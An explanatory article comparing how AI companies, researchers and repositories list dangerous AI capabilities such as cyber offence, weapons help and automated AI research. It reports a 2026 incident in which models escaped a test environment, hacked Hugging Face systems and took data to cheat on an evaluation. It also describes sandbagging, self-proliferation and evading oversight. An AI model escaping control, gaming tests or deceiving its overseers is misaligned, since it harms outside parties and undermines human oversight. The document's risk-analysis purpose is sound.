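# Lists of dangerous AI capabilities: company lists, research lists and expert consensus

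## What is a list of AI capabilities of concern?

A list of AI capabilities of concern names things an AI model can do, or might soon be able to do, that could contribute to severe harm. AI companies, academic researchers, expert panels and governments draw up such lists, mainly to decide what to test models for and when to add safeguards. Major developers' lists commonly include cyber attacks, the automation of AI research, and help with building biological weapons. Nearly all developers' published safety policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

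The lists come in four kinds. A company list is the set of capabilities or risk domains in a developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it will respond. A research list draws on its authors' own judgement or existing literature, without a formal vote. A panel list comes from a group of experts who propose, rate or rank the entries under a stated procedure. An official list appears in a law, a code of practice or a document from a government or international body.

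The lists are less separate than these labels suggest, because some of the same people were involved in several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sat on the outside review panel for *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, though the government states there that the paper does not represent the panel's views. He is also the first author of the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Casper co-authored both the 2026 edition of that report and a 2026 review of open problems in AI risk management. Agreement between two lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected groups had produced them.

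### From capability to harm

A cyber attack illustrates the difference between capability, harm and risk. A model's ability to find an unknown flaw in server software and write code that exploits it is a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. If criminals use the flaw to lock a hospital out of its records for a week, the harm is the effect on the hospital and its patients. Risk combines the probability of such a harm with its severity.

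The risk from a model can change while the model stays the same. It rises if more criminals get access, and falls if hospitals keep better backups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes in its draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives and resources, and on society's defences. A threat model connects a capability to a harm by describing who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI model would add at each step.

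Not every impressive skill belongs on a list of AI capabilities of concern. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno proposes a usable test: a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Writing a convincing phishing email barely meets this test if criminals already have good templates, but finding unknown software flaws on demand removes a major constraint, at least for a group that could never afford specialists.

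Lists often attach capability thresholds or risk thresholds to their entries. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards become necessary, for example when a model can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a cybercrime example in which the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. If p₀ is the probability of that damage without the model's release and p₁ the probability with it, the rule is p₁ − p₀ ≤ Y. Other industries already use numerical limits. US aviation rules, for instance, cap the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour.

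AI developers rely on capability thresholds instead mostly because they can test a model's abilities, whereas nobody can yet estimate p₁ reliably. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. A company first decides how much added risk is acceptable, then maps how the model's abilities could lead to the harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for day-to-day decisions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers were mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely this was, and warned that thresholds set this way can be too strict.

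Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still described capability thresholds as the usual way of deciding what risk to accept. They also objected that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete accident or attack. The terminology is confusing too. OpenAI called the thresholds in its 2023 framework "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model can do.

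A red line is stricter than either kind of threshold because it marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. An example would be a rule that no model may ever launch a cyber attack on its own initiative, however closely it is monitored. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar top tier of risk that is unacceptable under any circumstances, but they measure it by probability and severity.

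### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise use. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what already exists. The two can differ, as in this made-up example. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each attempt one serious intrusion a year and 2% succeed, so there are 20 successful attacks. A new model raises the success rate to 3%, which increases the total to 30. If the model also enables another 1,000 groups that previously lacked the skill to try, and they succeed at the same rate, the total is 60. The uplift for an existing group is only one percentage point, but the number of successful attacks has tripled. If defenders then use the same model to block half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the total falls to 30.

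A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use quite different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. If a company accepts any model that adds no more than one percentage point to attackers' success rate over its last release, the rate can climb from 2% to 7% in five releases, even though every release passes. Ziosi and colleagues report this worry as the "boiling frog". Comparison with a competitor's model has the same defect, because two companies can each justify a slightly riskier release by pointing to the other's latest one.

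### What a complete entry states

"Cyber capabilities" is a common heading but a poor entry, because it covers both a student's question about how a firewall works and an attack on a power grid. For deliberate misuse, NIST recommends that developers write a "threat profile" that names the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. For each profile, developers would then compare the model with existing tools and estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm. CSIS includes the actor's existing resources in the evaluation itself, along with the human and physical obstacles that would remain. Together, these proposals give an entry five parts: the capability, the user, the existing tools, the severity of the harm, and the test.

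Here is "cyber capabilities" rewritten on that pattern. The details are illustrative and come from no published list.

| Part of the entry | Completed version |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software and carries out a working intrusion with it, without an expert guiding the steps. |
| User | A criminal group of up to ten people with ordinary programming skills and no specialist in finding such flaws. |
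| Existing tools | Security scanners, attack kits for sale, and AI models that anyone could download on a fixed date. |
| Severity | A hospital network out of service for a week or more, or losses above $100 million. |
| Test | Teams with the group's skills attack an isolated replica of a company network, some with the model and some with the existing tools. The entry applies if the teams with the model succeed at least twice as often. |

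Changing the second row changes most of the others. NIST notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of flaws in different ways, so one capability needs two profiles. A state's intelligence service already employs people who find such flaws, so the model might add speed or scale. A test built around unskilled teams would not detect that benefit.

A model may also use a dangerous capability itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. No criminal group was involved. NIST's draft covers only deliberate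 misuse, so a developer that wrote threat profiles only on that pattern would have had an entry for cyber capabilities but no profile for this case.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways of testing, including the one in the last row of the table. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for the skill that most attackers lack. If specialists think most criminals are stopped by their inability to find unknown flaws, for example, testers check whether the model can find them. A threat simulation runs a substantial part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model, as in the table. Developers can start with the relative assessment, which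 is the simplest, and move to the more demanding methods if it doesn't settle the matter. If a list entry is as vague as "cyber", they can use only the relative assessment, because the entry is too broad for anyone to identify the bottleneck.

Any of the three can mislead. A low score shows that a model lacks a capability only if the model was not refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming. NIST adds that testers should allow for attackers who have more time and money than they do. The choice of task matters just as much, and the clearest figures on this come from biology. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing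 a multistage procedure.

The list as a whole also needs documentation. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register, the standard record of identified risks in other industries, should document its scope and assumptions, the methods used to find the risks, and the changes between versions. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether the compilers considered a missing capability and rejected it or never thought of it.

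### What depends on a listing

The list guides both testing and safeguards. The assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes check a model for capabilities that the developer specified in advance, so an unlisted capability may be found only by accident or after release. When a model reaches a listed threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular protections, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with protections in place. For the cyber entry above, a developer might restrict the strongest version of the model to vetted security professionals.

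The capabilities a government singles out can also affect what developers must report. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in terms of the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and providers of models that pose this risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents. However, the law initially classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is a rough proxy for capability. Under NIST's voluntary guidelines, developers would publish the methods and results of their capability tests.

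Research agendas draw on the same entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes threat models and biological misuse capabilities among its priorities, and names uplift studies as one way to clarify them. It also says that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems costing billions of dollars. An entry on a list can therefore have large financial consequences, which is a reason to check who wrote it.

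### The two errors

A list can leave out a capability that turns out to be dangerous, or include one that is harmless or mainly useful. Policymakers face the same choice on a larger scale, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is strong, they risk needless regulation, but if they wait, serious harm may occur without safeguards in place.

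In the cyber case, the first error harms people who had no part in writing the list, such as the hospital and its patients. The error can also be hard to undo, because a developer can do very little to withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers that anyone can download and run. The format of a capability list also leaves out some risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because tests of what a model can do may not reveal those risks.

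The second error is harmful because most cyber skills are dual-use: the same model can find software flaws for criminals to exploit or for engineers to fix. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job it said would otherwise have taken days. CSIS cites both cases in arguing against heavy restrictions on cyber-capable models. They show that a blanket entry for "cyber capabilities" would do harm, much of it to defenders and their customers. They are weaker evidence against a narrow entry like the one in the table, which could let vetted defenders keep their access.

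Unnecessary entries also take up testers' time. NIST warns that expertise in some of these domains is scarce and the relevant information closely guarded, so time spent on a harmless capability leaves less for dangerous ones. When a company compiles its own list, including too much delays its releases and loses it customers, while most of the harm from what it leaves out falls on outsiders.

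## How do AI companies choose what goes on their lists?

AI companies write their own lists, and the largest developers follow a broadly similar process. Staff work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, consult outside specialists, and check each candidate capability against the company's criteria for inclusion. The company's senior managers or board approve the list, and the company publishes it and revises it later. The outcome depends heavily on the criteria. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a very similar capability to its own.

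### Threat modelling

Most entries start as a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI model might help bring it about. They can also start with something models do well and ask how people could misuse it, or how it could cause harm by accident. Good threat modelling usually combines the two, because the first approach alone would miss catastrophes nobody had imagined, and the second alone would produce a long list of skills without showing which ones matter.

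Researchers then examine the most likely candidates for the list in more detail. They run forecasting studies, survey experts, hold workshops with biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists, play through scenarios in tabletop exercises, and study the history of comparable technologies. They aim to narrow a broad worry like "biological weapons" to a scenario that specifies the attacker, the tasks and the other tools involved. For example, an AI might help unskilled people make a known chemical weapon, or help experts develop a new biological weapon.

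According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each entry on its list as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Suppose that shutting down a power company requires an attacker to find a flaw, exploit it and stay hidden for a week. A model that excels at finding and exploiting flaws but gets caught within minutes would not have the minimum set for that path.

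The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers have limited evidence for these threat models about how harm would come about, and that any numbers they use are often experts' estimates. Nuclear engineers, by comparison, can often work from historical failure rates. Some AI developers also look for risks that aren't on their lists yet, by studying how customers use released models or by consulting experts in fields their lists don't cover.

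### The selection criteria

A capability needs more than a threat model to go on a list. The Forum gives four features of a risk that belongs in a framework: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for a "tracked category", the company's term for a capability that it measures for each covered deployment and prepares safeguards against. Four of the criteria closely match the Forum's features, and the fifth is that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.

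The exclusions in the last column are illustrative, apart from nuclear weapons, which OpenAI did take off its tracked list.

| Criterion | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk | The model is more than an equally good alternative to existing tools, such as search engines | "Net new": nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021 | A model that repeats textbook chemistry |
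| Severity | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A wave of AI-written scams that costs victims $1 billion |
| Pathway | A credible route to extreme harm, even an unlikely one | An identifiable causal route to severe harm | A prediction that chatbots will start a war, with no account of the steps |
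| Speed or permanence | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible | Felt immediately, or impossible to remedy | A slow decline in trust in the news |
| Measurability | No such criterion | Tests closely track the potential for harm | Help with nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study without classified information |

OpenAI's severity standard is much higher than the Forum's. A cyber attack that caused $50 billion of damage and hurt nobody would meet the Forum's standard but not OpenAI's. It would also count as catastrophic in the UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites and whose threshold is tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

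Measurability is an odd criterion because it can remove a plainly dangerous capability from a list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its tracked list in 2025, even though a nuclear weapon clearly meets the severity standard. It explained that the crucial expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that a company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles suggest that a model would add little to the danger, but the secrecy only limits how well OpenAI can test for it.

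The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, because it considers the risk plausible, new and potentially irremediable. It argues that progress could become too fast for the company's oversight to keep up. This worry is reasonable, but OpenAI also describes the consequences as hard to predict, so it isn't obvious how the risk meets a threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

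OpenAI keeps a second list, called "research categories", for capabilities that concern it but don't meet the criteria for its tracked list. It is working on better threat models and tests for these. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Sandbagging does no harm by itself, but it makes all other test results less trustworthy. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI considers the threat models for this capability too immature for the tracked list but says it could qualify later.

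The Frontier Model Forum also reports an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes both models that act against human intentions and models that automate AI research. Six Forum members had frameworks at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and each framework covered at least two of the three domains. The consensus is loose, because nobody voted on it and a company could omit one domain and still count as part of it.

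The companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and it lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use. Two months after OpenAI published its criteria, the Forum published its four features in a report on its members' existing practices. The close match between the two sets is therefore not independent evidence that they are the right ones.

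### Approval, publication and revision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still gives the advisory group a reviewing role and the board committee a supervising one.

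Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind says that the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each update, but doesn't name them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes the framework's governance section as thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

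All three companies publish their frameworks, but some explain their changes in more detail than others. Anthropic promises to release each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a change log that gives reasons for the changes. According to the commentary, Google DeepMind issued no press release for its April 2026 version. It added a note about that version to its announcement of the previous one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Some companies now also publish separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) released one in May to show how its practices fit Californian and EU rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

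Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and has published four versions since May 2024. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes are attempts to define entries more precisely. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, which is meant to capture runaway acceleration. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

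OpenAI's revisions have not kept up with its models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two capability thresholds. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold, but still linked to the framework page from April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite since.

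### What four companies list now

Meta replaced its original framework in April 2026. The new one, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), adds loss of control to the existing chemical, biological and cyber risks. The four companies' lists are now as follows.

| Company | Current framework | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced) | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
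| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

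OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "tracked" differently. OpenAI's "tracked categories" are its main list. Google DeepMind's main entries are "critical capability levels", and its "tracked capability levels", added in version 3.1 of its framework, are a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the lower tier covers CBRN weapons and models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight.

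Some entries depend on how a model is used as well as what it can do. Anthropic's entry on misaligned systems applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act on their own and use subterfuge. The same model could fall under the entry when used inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successor, but not when used as a homework helper. Anthropic's entry on automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

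### METR's comparison of twelve policies

Companies other than these four also have lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it isn't a neutral observer of them.

METR names biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research as the most common threat models. In its summary table, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons and ten cover offensive cyber operations (eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts), but only six cover automated AI research. Two policies, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, cover persuasion or manipulation.

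All of the twelve policies except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. Cohere and NVIDIA also choose risks differently. METR observes that both emphasise risks in particular domains instead of concentrating on catastrophe. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA's includes cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, but also large-scale unlawful discrimination. NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category according to the model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy.

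Most of Cohere's entries would fail OpenAI's severity test. They may still make sense for a company that sells to businesses, because a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications is far more likely to discriminate unlawfully than to cause a pandemic. Cohere's list is no worse than OpenAI's, because the two companies are asking about different harms.

METR's comparison is out of date for three of the four companies in the table above. It covers Meta's policy from before Meta added loss of control, Google DeepMind's from before version 3.1, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, for which METR listed cyber operations as a threat model.

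### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its first framework, a beta version from late 2023, and removed it in version 2. OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for inclusion, which apply only to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, says the company would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

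The argument about society is weak because it also applies to capabilities that OpenAI kept on its list. OpenAI's plan for the most dangerous biological capabilities includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its plan for cyber capabilities includes better policies for cyberdefence.

The argument from the criteria is better, since it is hard to trace a particular death to a persuasive chatbot. But OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so they weren't a test fixed in advance. OpenAI doesn't explain how persuasion fares on each criterion. It also left persuasion out of its research categories, which include nuclear capabilities and are meant for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

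### Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation

Five months later, by contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a capability to its list. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind connected the addition to its research on how generative AI manipulates people, according to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for the capability, including studies with human participants.

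If those tests work, they show that manipulation can be measured, which removes one possible objection to the entry. They don't show that manipulation could cause catastrophic harm, and Google DeepMind acknowledges this. In version 3.1, the company labels the entry "exploratory", calls the research nascent, and warns that the entry may change substantially.

Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach this level, partly because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself. That is close to an argument for leaving manipulation out under the Forum's standards, whose fourth feature is harm that is instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI similarly requires harm to be immediate or irremediable. Google DeepMind doesn't, so the two companies could agree on every fact about persuasive AI and still reach opposite decisions about whether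 to list it.

### Anthropic drops its references to cyber

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) said the aim was to reinforce what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make the company's decisions more transparent. In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone to add safeguards, less careful developers would set the pace. For that reason, it now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

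In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations or radiological and nuclear risks, and that the new text gave no reason for the change. They also point out that cyber had never been a formal category. The old policy described it as a capability under "active assessment", which meant that Anthropic was watching it but had not set a threshold. Anthropic therefore did not abolish a cyber threshold, although METR's table could easily give the impression that it did.

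Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That fits the current policy's definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month would be terrible but might not meet that definition. However, this is a guess about the company's reasons, and the change log in the latest version of the policy doesn't confirm it.

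The omission means that no level of cyber skill triggers anything under Anthropic's policy by itself. Anthropic may still address cyber attacks, since it says that it deals with other concerns outside this policy. Six months after Anthropic removed the references, OpenAI placed Astra in its highest cyber tier and announced stronger safeguards for it. Anthropic's removal is the least explained of the three revisions, and it concerns a capability that the Forum had counted among its domains of consensus eight months earlier.

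### What outside experts contribute

Outside experts mostly supply knowledge that AI companies lack. They help build threat models, estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and try to make a model behave dangerously before the company releases it. Specialists also write many of the tests. For example, domain experts developed OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the initial idea to releasing the weapon. Some of the questions are about fixing problems in the laboratory, and writing them or judging the answers takes specialist knowledge.

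The companies decide when to ask outside experts for help and what to do with their advice. OpenAI includes outside feedback in its choice of categories "where appropriate", and its Safety Advisory Group can choose to seek an independent opinion on the evidence, which becomes one of the things it considers. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed" when a model approaches one of its levels. None of the three companies says that outside experts vote on what belongs on its list, or that it must publish the advice it rejects.

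The same is true when a company decides whether a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, because of internal test results and expert assessments. OpenAI doesn't say that the experts made the decision.

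Anthropic gives outsiders the most formal role, though they review its risk assessments and not its choice of entries. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain how it chose the catastrophic risks it assesses. Outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their disagreements with it, but they can't block a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, although the board and the Trust must also approve the report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

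## How do researchers compile lists without an expert panel?

Researchers can write a list from their own judgement, combine other people's published lists, or adapt a list from a field that has faced a similar problem. A list made in any of these ways is only as good as its stated reasons and sources. The sources also need checking for overlap. For example, one of the best-known research lists supplied much of another list's description of dangerous capabilities.

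### Nine capabilities chosen by judgement

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. It predates the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The last column of the table below compares its list with the four company lists from the previous section.

| Capability | What the model could do | Place on the four company lists in 2026 |
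|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and avoid detection once inside | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to withhold | No separate entry |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't | Google DeepMind; OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many actors | No entry |
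| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones | All four, for chemical and biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to setbacks | OpenAI's research categories, as long-range autonomy |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or improve existing ones at dangerous tasks | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
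| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell testing from real use | No separate entry |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, and buy computing power to run other AI systems | OpenAI's research categories, as autonomous replication and adaptation |

Shevlane and colleagues looked for capabilities that could lead to "extreme" harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. They chose most of the nine because they are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. They chose others, such as situational awareness, because they would help a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) evade human oversight. They left out generally useful skills like browsing the internet, even though these could contribute to both kinds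 of danger.

That rationale is reasonable but short. The paper's table cites no source for any entry, and the authors don't explain how they chose these nine. They thank the participants in two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Those conversations may have shaped the list, but the authors report no vote or ranking. They call the list non-exhaustive and warn that nobody can anticipate every plausible route to extreme harm.

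Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from universities and research organisations, and included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Yoshua Bengio. Company staff had an advantage because they had access to the newest models and knew which tests were practical. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4's cybersecurity skills, and the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation. Google DeepMind was developing tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word.

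The list may therefore lean towards capabilities that the authors' organisations were already studying. There is little sign that company employees left out capabilities that were awkward for their employers, since one of the nine is AI development, which is those companies' own business.

Developers' own frameworks have since replaced the list in practice. Weapons, cyber-offence and AI development remain on most of the four company lists, but political strategy is no longer on any of them. The overlap doesn't show that the companies took these entries from the paper. One entry describes a model that breaks out of its environment by exploiting a flaw in the underlying system, and OpenAI's models did much the same in July 2026. But the entry goes much further and also describes models that support themselves financially.

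### Collecting risks from earlier frameworks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) draws on classifications of AI risk that other people have published. The team, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, collects these in a public database and sorts the risks into common categories. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It covers dangerous capabilities along with many other risks, such as discrimination, job losses and pollution.

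The researchers found 17,288 records by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts for suggestions. Two of them screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions and moved the records most likely to be relevant to the top. They stopped after 7,945 records, when no more relevant ones were appearing. They then read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. They added 31 more from further recommendations up to December 2025.

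The researchers included only documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks. They excluded anything not in English and work on a single industry or a single type of risk, so even a careful list of dangerous biological capabilities would not qualify.

Next, the researchers copied each risk into a spreadsheet, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. They counted both headings and subheadings, so a section called "Privacy risks" and an entry under it about leaking sensitive information could become two of the 1,725 items.

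To sort the items, the researchers started with an existing classification of the risks of language models, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. One researcher sorted 100 risks into it, looked for themes among those that didn't fit, and added or renamed categories for them. He repeated this with another 100 and then sorted the remaining 577 risks in the database at the time. After comments from the rest of the team, the scheme had seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The final version covers 1,506 of the 1,725 items. The other 219 were too vague or didn't describe a risk.

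Sorting also involves judgement, even when the wording is someone else's. A single reviewer put each item in the one subdomain that seemed most relevant, with team discussion where needed. Suppose one framework includes "criminals will use AI to write malware" and another includes "models may acquire offensive cyber skills". The first belongs under cyberattacks and weapons and the second under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", although both authors may have the same risk in mind. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a second reviewer would have reduced the risk of error, and that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way.

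### Why frequent mention is not evidence of danger

Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents in the database, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, dangerous capabilities in 26%, and risks from interactions among several AI systems in 7%. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so these figures don't rank the risks by danger.

The counts partly reflect who has published most. Three of the 74 documents are successive papers by Weidinger and overlapping co-authors, so a risk named in all three counts three times. The collection also includes two editions of the International AI Safety Report and two versions of the same safety benchmark. Counting individual risks instead of documents distorts the results in another way, because one author may write "cyber attacks" where another lists phishing, malware and the discovery of software flaws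 under a general heading. The first author then adds one item to the count and the second adds four, including the heading, regardless of how serious either threat is.

Familiarity also affects how often a danger is mentioned. Researchers could study biased hiring software years before anyone could study large groups of AI agents working together, so newer dangers start with fewer mentions. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated severity directly and put dangerous capabilities among the five subdomains with the most severe expected harm, despite that 26%.

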